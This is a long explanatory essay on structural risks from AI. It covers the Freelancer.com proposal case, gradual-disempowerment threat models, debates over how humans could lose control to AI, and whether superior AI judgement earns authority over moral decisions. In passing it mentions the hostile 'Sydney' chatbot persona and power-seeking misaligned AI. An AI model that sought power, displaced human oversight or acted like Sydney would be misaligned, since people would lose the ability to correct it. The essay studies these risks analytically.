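# Structural risks from advanced AI and the legitimacy of human judgement

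## What structural risk is, and what it means for judgement to be legitimate

Structural risk is risk that arises because a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. The term entered AI governance, the study of how societies should steer the development and use of AI, around 2019. Most discussion then covered system failures and deliberate misuse, and some researchers thought this left out a good deal. Their examples ranged from nuclear strategy to monopolies. A less familiar possible example is AI's effect on moral judgement. Juries, parliaments and hospital committees settle moral questions on behalf of other people, and this works smoothly only while those people accept these bodies' right to decide. That acceptance might weaken if machines plainly outperform people at other difficult intellectual work.

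Freelancer.com offers a small and fairly well-documented case of structural harm. Employers there post short jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers reply with a written proposal and a price. An employer may get around 60 replies within minutes. A proposal tailored to the job used to be a useful sign, because tailoring took effort and the people who made the effort tended to do the job well. In April 2023 the site added a tool that wrote a proposal in one click, and employers could not see who had used it. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert compared the market before and after, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Employers became much less willing to pay extra for a tailored proposal, and reasonably so, because tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

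Other things were changing in the same months, so Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market and simulated it with only the value of writing removed. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These percentages depend on the model and deserve less confidence than the before-and-after comparison. Making writing easier does not always have this effect. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode about his research, the economist Bo Cowgill says that under some conditions generative AI reveals skill more sharply. *Labor market signals* (2026), whose results are closer to Galdin and Silbert's, found that language models improved cover letters, most of all those of weaker applicants, but made the letters less informative to recruiters.

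On Freelancer.com, the tool worked as designed and freelancers used it as the site invited them to, but employers still became worse at telling which freelancers were good. No freelancer could have fixed this alone, because employers would have had no way to tell a proposal written by hand from one written by the tool.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The standard account of such cases comes from the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, for instance to fake a voice for a fraud. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories draw attention to the last step in a long chain of causes, so policy also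 concentrates on that step, by trying to make engineers more careful and deter criminals more effectively.

They began instead by asking whether the risk would fall much if one agent behaved differently. It would if the risk came from a single engineer's carelessness or a single criminal's malice. But in many situations, they argued, the risk would stay about the same, because the circumstances would push somebody else into the same choice. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

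Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Railways that worked as designed therefore gave a government that meant only to defend itself reason to mobilise early, and gave its neighbours reason to see this as a threat. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of how a structural cause could work than as evidence that one did.

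AI and the structures around it can each influence the other. AI can change the structure, as in their example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to track submarines and missile launchers that used to be safe, even a state with no aggressive aims would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Existing structures can also shape AI, as in their example of the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new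 chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

The Uber crash fits the one-agent question less well than the railways do. If one engineer had insisted on keeping the brake enabled, the victim would probably have lived. But the pressure would have remained, and would likely have led to another dangerous shortcut, at Uber or at a rival. So the answer depends on whether the question is about this death or about deaths of this kind. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the second reading to whole organisations. It draws on three earlier technological disasters to argue that AI developers can complete every safety process they have and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because the drift happens through those same processes. This is an argument from analogy, and a developer could reply that its processes differ from the ones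 that failed before.

### A class of risk, or a way of looking at risk

People who use the term disagree about what kind of thing it refers to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of very capable AI, treats structural risks as one of four areas, alongside misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes. The paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This is a stricter version of the 2019 question. The Uber crash probably would not meet the definition, but Freelancer.com would. Shah and colleagues add that their areas overlap and do not cover everything.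 They leave structural risks out of the plan because, they argue, these often call for new norms or institutions that a developer is badly placed to supply.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, prefer to treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. Using a language model to flood the internet with falsehoods involves malice, but the model's developers may have released it because of reputational incentives. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk. In a later comment under the piece, Clarke called the whole framework mostly an unnecessary abstraction. He thought it enough to keep in mind that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture.

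In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) says he thinks the large majority of the risk that AI poses to human survival is structural, much as climate change is. He worries that "accident" implies nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who knew the danger and went ahead. Rohin Shah, who led the DeepMind paper, replied under the post that the words have the opposite connotations for him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Shah has a point. Calling a harm structural explains why one actor would find it hard to prevent, but it doesn't show that everyone involved behaved well, and the Uber engineers are a fair example.

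How much the imprecision of "structural risk" matters depends on how the term is used. Dividing a research budget between structural and other risks requires boundaries that nobody has managed to draw. But the loose category works well enough for identifying cases like Freelancer.com, which involve no evident malfunction or malice.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks by where they start. Some start with an existing social structure, as when competition leads a company to release an untested model. Others start with the AI system, as when recommendation algorithms gradually shift what people believe and want. He also includes feedback loops, such as an arms race in which each side's investment justifies the other's. He admits that it is hard to say whether the social structure or the technology comes first, and that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective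 than as a category. His most relevant example concerns intelligence agencies. Analysts have far more data than they can read, which gives them a strong incentive to use AI. Kilian fears that they will come to defer to outputs they cannot inspect, mistaking speed and scale for accuracy. He presents this as a possibility and has no data on how often it happens.

Many authors write "systemic" where others write "structural". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "systemic risks" for emergent threats that no single actor intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy, which it lists alongside risks from misuse and malfunctions. In finance, where the term has a longer history, systemic risk is the risk that a whole connected system breaks down, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail.

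*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, must significantly affect the EU market, and must be able to spread at scale through products built on those models. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The paper objects that a smaller model deep inside an important institution can do comparable damage, and its own scheme includes AI built into government, finance or law enforcement as one of four levels at which systemic risk arises. The code of practice that accompanies the Act specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A slow loss of faith in human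 judgement is better called structural than systemic. It would be hard to place under any of these four risks, and it need not be systemic in the financial sense either, because an institution can lose standing for years without collapsing.

### Legitimacy, authority and deference

Suppose a hospital has an ethics committee of two doctors, a nurse, a lawyer, a chaplain and a retired bus driver from the town. Many such committees only give advice, but this one makes the final decision when a family cannot agree. A man has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks. One of his daughters wants treatment to continue, and the other is sure he would have hated this. The committee consults an AI system, which estimates his chance of waking and recommends that the doctors withdraw treatment.

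The committee has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide for this family. Philosophers disagree about where such a right would come from, and candidates include a fair procedure, the consent of the people affected and the quality of the decisions. The committee has perceived legitimacy if the daughters, the ward staff and the town believe that it has the right. Either can exist without the other. If the hospital's finance director had secretly packed the committee with people who would free up beds, the family might mistakenly trust it completely. The town might also distrust a scrupulously fair committee. Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, but they cannot settle whether the committee has the right to decide.

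Authority also comes in two forms that are easily confused. A source has epistemic authority when its claims give others good reason to believe them. If the system's past estimates have been accurate, there is good reason to believe its estimate of the man's chance of waking. Practical authority is the right to decide what others are to do. A neurologist may know more about coma than everyone else in the building and still have no right to switch off the ventilator without the committee's approval. The same would be true of a machine that knew more than the neurologist. Anyone who thinks the machine's knowledge does give it that right needs an argument beyond its accuracy.

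Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, in place of one's own. The lawyer, who believes that treatment should continue but votes to withdraw it because the system recommended withdrawal, is deferring. If the chaplain reads the system's reasoning, finds a consideration she had missed and changes her mind, she is not deferring, since the same argument from the bus driver would have moved her just as much. The nurse, who counts the recommendation as one consideration among several, is somewhere in between. If the committee votes to continue treatment, its decision is an override, a human decision that goes against a machine's recommendation. A hybrid decision is one in which AI recommends and people have the final say, as they do here.

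People can rely on a machine without thinking that it has any right to decide, as hospitals do with blood analysers. Our committee might follow the AI system's recommendation in 98 cases out of 100 because its members are tired, because they fear a lawsuit if they override the system and turn out to be wrong, or because they think its predictions are better than theirs. They might also follow it because they have come to believe that the decision properly belongs to the machine. The log of cases would look the same whichever reason applied, but only the last reason would mean that the committee had lost legitimacy in its own eyes.

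Frequent overrides in the log can also be mistaken for a sign of health. A committee may override the system every week, but if the daughters have come to think that the machine should have decided, they will see every override as an abuse of power. Perceived legitimacy depends on the people who live under a decision at least as much as on those who make it, and an override count doesn't measure what the people living under the decision think.

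The erosion hypothesis is that visible AI superiority in some domains will lower the perceived legitimacy of human moral judgement. It concerns what people believe, so it could be true even if the committee's actual right to decide stayed the same. It is narrower than gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. If true, it would describe a structural risk in the sense of the 2019 question, because the erosion would happen even though nobody attacks the committee and the AI system works. One member who defends her own judgement changes little once families, insurers and the hospital's lawyers all treat the system's recommendation as the answer.

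### Where AI now beats specialists

In some fields, AI already has the superiority that the hypothesis presupposes, and some of it is very recent. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of research-level problems. That is the developer's own figure, but the research organisation Epoch AI also ranks the model first in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index.

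AI has improved at forecasting faster than forecasters expected. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI was level with superforecasters, the people with the best track records, on the institute's own set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

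*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares these tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with one of the AI forecasting firms, so he has no obvious motive to play the results down. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute also think that AI remains worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, of the form "if the government does this, what happens to that?", though they had no current measurement and were preparing one. Decision-makers need conditional forecasts most. The ethics committee, for example, wants to know what will happen to the man if treatment continues and if it stops.

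Results on messier work are weaker. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists 59.3% for the same model on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a benchmark of automating multi-step workflows. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that human testers nearly always solve, the model scored 99.9% when the test setup let it keep its reasoning between moves and 62.7% otherwise. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has cautioned that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

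AI's clearest victories over people are mostly in domains where someone can check the answer. A benchmark maths problem has a known solution, and a forecasting question can be checked on a set date. (Being checkable doesn't guarantee success, as the office benchmarks show, but without it the public can't see who did better.) The man's chance of waking can also be checked, because with enough patients the hospital could compare the system's estimates with what happened and find out whether it beats the neurologist. But there is no date on which anyone will learn whether the committee ought to withdraw treatment, given that chance and two daughters who disagree. A machine can therefore build a public record of beating people at prognosis without having a comparable record on the moral question. The erosion hypothesis requires people who respect the machine's prognoses to extend that respect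 to its moral judgements, even without such a record.

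## Theories of how AI could weaken institutions without attacking them

Theories of how AI could weaken institutions without attacking them mostly concern changes in which people lose influence because an institution no longer depends on them. Suppose a hospital arranges its beds, staffing and insurance contracts around an AI system's recommendations, so that every override creates a week of extra work for several people. The hospital's ethics committee would still meet, but its members would learn to save their objections for rare cases. The committee could end up deciding very little even if the whole town still respected it. A loss of respect for human judgement can speed up such changes or result from them, but most of the theories don't treat it as the initial cause.

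### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state for good, even if AI improved only in small steps and AI systems never plotted to take power. They call this an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity would permanently lose most of what it could have achieved, and might die out.

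Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims. The first is that the large systems people live in, such as markets and governments, broadly produce what people want, though this isn't guaranteed. They call this "alignment", a word that AI researchers usually reserve for whether an AI system does what people want of it. The claim doesn't require existing systems to be just or to satisfy everybody.

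The second claim is that two things restrain these systems. People control them explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, which restrains them even when nobody is trying to. A government that let its people starve would soon run out of soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit restraint may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

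If AI supplies the labour and thought, the implicit restraint weakens, and so does much of the explicit control, since a strike doesn't frighten an employer who can run the factory without the strikers. The theory depends mainly on this third claim, which in turn depends on a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that part as well. AI can't yet do it reliably, as its weaker results on office work show, so present economies are a poor test of the theory.

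The remaining claims are about why the damage would grow. Where a system already rewards conduct that harms people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people have. Trouble in one system will spread to the others. And if they all drift in the same direction, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has stayed steady for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that today's economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money mainly because she earns it too. If AI did the work, workers would lose their wages and have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to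 make what those workers want. The two figures show how heavily the economy relies on people now, but they are a poorer guide to how much influence people would lose, because consumers also spend pensions, dividends and benefits.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand control to AI because those that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a skilled employee takes years to train, and employing one means paying payroll taxes and following safety rules. Expectations about what AI will soon do add to the pressure to adopt it. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays has little reason to spend ten years learning to read them, and the resulting shortage of radiologists gives hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

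People could lose influence in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but control a shrinking share of economic activity. This would be hard to notice because growth figures would look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument about culture comes from evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs used to spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems can now produce cultural material, and could eventually pass it on and consume it with little human involvement, which would remove this check on harmful beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's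 Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. Sydney did little harm, but it spread without anyone choosing to preserve it, partly because machines reproduce it easily.

Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Kulveit and colleagues say that modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish but have little effect on where society is heading.

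States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and interpret the law, and those people can refuse. Soldiers may decline to fire on the population they come from, and a clerk may see that a rule was never meant for the case in front of her. Automating security forces and government offices would leave fewer people in a position to do either. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In the extreme version, the state treats human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk.

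That last stage is close to the erosion hypothesis, but in this part of Kulveit and colleagues' account, human judgement loses its standing only after the state has stopped needing people. Under the erosion hypothesis, that loss of standing would come early.

### A state that lives on AI profits

A hypothetical example shows how the restraint would weaken. A government raises 100 billion a year, with 80 billion from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy, and 20 billion from taxes on company profits. A one-month general strike costs it nearly 7 billion, or about 7% of its annual revenue, even if profits don't suffer. The finance minister also has a selfish reason to fund schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy workers pay more tax.

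Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Government revenue has doubled to 200 billion, with 180 billion coming from taxes on the profits of a few AI companies and 20 billion from taxes on wages. The government sends every citizen a generous monthly payment. A general strike now costs it less than 1% of revenue, and spending on schools no longer brings in more tax. The only people the minister has to keep happy are the executives of those few companies. Citizens have to be careful not to offend the minister, because the government pays most of their income and could cut it.

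Elections continue throughout, and a government that cut the payments might well lose the next one. But votes alone would have to give people the influence over government that they once got from votes, strikes and taxes together. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. The state makes up for people's lost income, and people then depend more heavily on the state just as it needs them less. They give two other reasons to expect the problem to spread. Money buys political influence whatever its owner wants, as the tobacco industry showed for decades. And companies, ministries and broadcasters all have the same incentive to replace people with AI, so no sector can be expected to avoid the problem and correct it in the others.

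Kulveit and colleagues draw their main evidence on taxation from "rentier states", whose governments live largely on income from oil or similar sources. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and democracy followed about two generations later. Norway fits the analogy poorly because it earned a fortune from oil and remained a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it went on taxing wages. The comparison gives some reason to think that governments find it easier to neglect people they don't need, but it doesn't show that established democracies would do so.

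### Slow damage, sudden collapse and the AI already in use

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the paper on the EU's definition of systemic risk, has a theory that ends more violently. She distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which powerful AI strikes suddenly, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms add up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in her accumulative scenario: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security and to shared knowledge, surveillance and loss of trust, economic upheaval, and violations of rights. In her theory, society could survive any one of these harms, but together they wear down its ability to recover until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. For example, a country might survive a large cyberattack while its banks are sound and people believe the news, but collapse after the same attack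 ten years later.

Kasirzadeh's account therefore predicts visible trouble well before the final shock, such as frauds, breaches and recoveries that take longer each time. Relative disempowerment, by contrast, needs no final shock and might come with falling crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Kasirzadeh also counts deliberate attacks among the causes, so her account isn't purely structural.

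In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) think AI has already begun to damage institutions. They write about the AI that organisations use now, including language models, facial recognition and automated content moderation. They conclude that these systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press, even when people use them as designed.

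Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and routines of a field such as medicine or law. A particular hospital or court is an organisation, and it draws its legitimacy from the institution it belongs to. Newspapers, for example, earn legitimacy by checking facts and lose it when they fail to print corrections. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. Because perceived legitimacy is part of the mechanism they describe, their theory is closer to the erosion hypothesis than either of the other two.

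These theories describe three kinds of damage, all of which could happen to a hospital ethics committee that uses an AI system. Its members might stop working through the medical evidence because the system's summaries look reliable, and so lose the skill to notice a bad one. The hospital might apply the system's recommendation automatically unless somebody objects within a day, which would remove the meeting where somebody would have objected. And if members read the recommendation at home and vote by phone, a bus driver on the committee would not hear why the chaplain is uneasy.

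Hartzog and Silbey add that institutions survive by adapting. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the vaccine succeeded. Somebody had to argue that its original purpose was finished. Hartzog and Silbey fear that automated organisations will have fewer such arguments and will stay as they were when the AI was introduced.

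In Hartzog and Silbey's theory, an institution can decay even if the AI is mediocre, because AI only has to seem accurate for people to hand over the work. Kulveit and colleagues' theory requires AI that is good enough to replace people. Hartzog and Silbey's claim can also be checked sooner. If they are right, courts and universities that adopted AI heavily should already be doing worse than similar ones that held back, and part of the harm should be a loss of trust.

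According to the abstract of Andrew Perlman's response in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. Real courts are slow, and real universities don't always welcome free inquiry. An AI tool that helped a court clear a two-year backlog might make the court more legitimate in the eyes of people waiting for a judgment. Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions were fragile before AI and that slow, expensive ones lose public trust, but they reply that safeguards on AI tend to fail when people are under pressure to save money or finish quickly. That is a good reason to expect many bad deployments, but it falls well short of showing that AI will destroy institutions in general.

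In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the paper one of the most lucid he had read in years but thought its claim too broad. He wanted the word "generative" in the paper's title because the argument applies to current approaches, not to every AI one could imagine.

The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret a fall in trust. A review of Hartzog and Silbey in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend each other's work, begins by observing that polls have shown trust in civic institutions dropping year after year. A further drop after a court or newspaper adopts AI might only continue that trend.

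### Would people lose control, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, thinks the paper by Kulveit and colleagues offers a useful way of looking at other risks but makes a weak case that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He calls his notes very rough, the product of a couple of days' work, but they cover the economy, culture and the state, and two of the paper's authors replied to them.

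Davidson accepts that human wages would disappear, but argues that people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that cost. He concludes that wealth would become very concentrated but would still belong to humans.

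Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, so a population that lives on investments relies on the state more than one that can work. In an example from the discussion under the post, a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, whereas a worker who loses her savings can keep earning. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter answered that the same rules would restrict AI systems at least as much. The restriction helps explain why some people would get much richer than others, but it doesn't give AI an advantage over people.

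Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as customers, because they would have the money. He also expects that people who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were doing well. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what customers want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts on X, run from India and Pakistan by people with little money. He thinks these accounts influence the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson pointed out that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. Ownership would help only if the owners cared about the effects. Plenty of people already publish clickbait because it pays, and a company that owned thousands of AI writers would have the same motive.

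Davidson found it hardest to imagine how the leaders of governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. There are perhaps a few dozen such leaders, and they would have truthful, extremely capable advisers and want to keep control. Kulveit answered that formal power can separate from real power. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it is spent. Similarly, if AI systems served the state as an organisation, its nominal leaders could end up signing whatever they were given.

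A commenter pointed out that the English kings' loss of power resembles a violent takeover more than a slow slide, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and a later revolt removed James II. The commenter offered French aristocrats as a better precedent for the slow version. They read Voltaire and other witty commoners who argued against aristocratic privilege, and some were sincerely persuaded. This is fairly close to the erosion hypothesis, since a ruling group came to doubt its own right to rule. But the commenter said that aristocrats put up with Voltaire's opinions because few writers were as funny, whereas AI could easily make witty arguments for either side, and readers could choose the side that flattered them.

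Part of the disagreement is over the word "misaligned". Kulveit said that his argument holds even if AI does roughly what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He agreed that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if alignment meant doing what humanity would want after careful reflection. Davidson also disagreed on substance. He said that if AI met even the weaker standard, he would worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, and he thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be a good thing. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI does as it pleases. Competitors who refused such a bargain could fall behind before the hundred years ended.

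Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. In this scenario, people who benefit from handing over control adopt beliefs that excuse it, and those who object own less and less of the economy. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because large cultural changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer by then.

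If Davidson is right, a small group of owners and officials ends up in control, and the rest of the public has as little say as it would under AI. His objection makes the total disempowerment of humanity look less likely, but it does little to undermine the claim that ordinary people's institutions could weaken as the economy stops depending on those people.

Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Neither estimate comes from a model or a record of similar cases, because none exists. Theories of this kind can show how a state might come to neglect its citizens, but not how often states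 in that position would do so.

### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's account both include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse. He says they leave out feedback in which a harm provokes a response that limits it. Societies argue about new technologies and often fight over them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce similar conflict, perhaps between people who depend on AI companies for their living and people who have lost their jobs to AI.

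The criticism that Kulveit and colleagues neglect organised opposition is partly fair. They consider corrective feedback, and much of their discussion of how problems spread explains why they expect it to fail. They argue that redistribution makes people dependent on the state, that a state strong enough to protect culture could also control it, and that police with good enough AI could stop a protest before it grew. But they mostly describe remedies that somebody might try, and include almost no organised opponents. A union that wins a strike early, while employers still need its members, could change which jobs get automated and who receives the profits.

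Timing therefore matters a lot, and neither side can say much about it. Resistance is easiest while institutions still need people, which is also when the threat looks least urgent. Davidson assumes that a slow problem leaves time to respond and would put off most of the work until the problem is clearer. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by then people will have lost the means to respond. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

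Jedlička also doubts that every country would change at the same speed. Kulveit and colleagues describe global and permanent disempowerment, while he expects Europe's labour protections and China's control of its economy to produce different results from those in the United States. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't. The strength of that pressure would depend on how much advantage a country gains by removing people from decisions, which nobody has measured.

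Jedlička's most original point is that people act on what they believe a technology means, sometimes long before it can do what they fear or hope. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Belief in a prediction can also stop it from coming true. If enough people expect AI to take control, they may force governments to restrict it, which could prevent the takeover. Jedlička calls a break in society caused by the mere anticipation of superhuman AI a "social singularity". He leaves open whether it would stop AI, speed it up or make no difference in the end, so the idea adds possible futures but doesn't help predict which to expect.

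If this is right, a machine's record alone won't determine whether people come to see it as a moral authority. One of the two daughters might watch the hospital's system make accurate prognoses for years and conclude that it should decide about her father too, while her sister might conclude from the same record that the committee needs protecting. Psychologists call the second response reactance, the urge to reclaim a freedom that seems threatened. Reactance would work against the erosion hypothesis, since some people would insist more firmly that humans decide as the machine improved.

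## Does judging better give a machine the right to decide?

The daughter who wants the hospital's system to decide about her father may be mistaken, or she may have noticed something her sister missed. If she is right, the ethics committee deserves to lose some of its standing, and the erosion hypothesis describes a kind of progress. Experiments and surveys can't settle whether she is right, because that depends on whether judging better than people would give a machine the right to decide for them.

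### Five steps from skill to authority

The erosion hypothesis packs together several claims that could be true or false separately. The literature has no standard way of separating them, so the following division is this reference's own:

1. AI becomes visibly better than people in domains where anyone can check the answer.
2. People infer that it is also competent on moral questions.
3. They start to defer to it on those questions.
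4. Going against its judgement comes to need an excuse.
5. Institutions give it authority that people used to hold, and people gradually lose the ability to notice and correct its mistakes.

All five are factual predictions. The first has largely come true in mathematics and is coming true in forecasting, and psychologists have begun experiments on the second. The steps might happen in a different order. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the loss of respect for human judgement comes late.

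Whether people would be right to take these steps is a separate question. If skill at checkable problems were good evidence of moral skill, it would be reasonable to infer moral competence from it and to give the machine some deference. Asking people to justify disagreeing with a machine is already reasonable in some cases, since a doctor who ignores a reliable blood test ought to have a reason. But asking for a justification whenever somebody disagrees with a machine about right and wrong, or handing it the decision, makes sense only if the machine has something like practical authority. Even if the other steps are justified, losing the ability to correct mistakes is a disadvantage, because a very good judge still makes some.

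### Raz's argument for obeying a better judge

The best-known argument that better judgement can create practical authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already had reason to do.

His main test is the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes in full. According to the thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would act better on the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour already has reason to avoid the rocks. The harbour pilot passes the test if the captain would avoid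 them more reliably by obeying the pilot than by reading the water himself.

Raz adds that a binding directive replaces the reasons it was based on, whereas advice is added to them. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the ethics committee alone would decide 80 cases in 100 correctly and the AI system 90, and that somebody could tell, which is a large assumption. The two agree in 80 cases and are right in 75 of those. They disagree in the other 20, and the system is right in 15. The committee gets 80 cases right if it always follows its own judgement and 90 if it always follows the system. If it overrides the system in half of the disagreements, choosing them no better than chance, it gets 85 right. So a reliably better machine seems to pass the test, which doesn't require an authority to be human.

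The philosopher Quigley argues that this reasoning instead shows people would do better to obey the state out of automatic habit, except when something looks badly wrong, than to surrender their judgement to it. The same logic applies to the committee. Suppose that in four of the five cases where it is right and the system is wrong, the error is glaring, perhaps because the system has mixed up two patients' records. A committee that follows the system except when it sees such an error scores 94. The gain disappears if members see glaring errors that aren't there. Still, the example shows that even someone who cares only about results has reason to keep overrides easy and people capable of making them.

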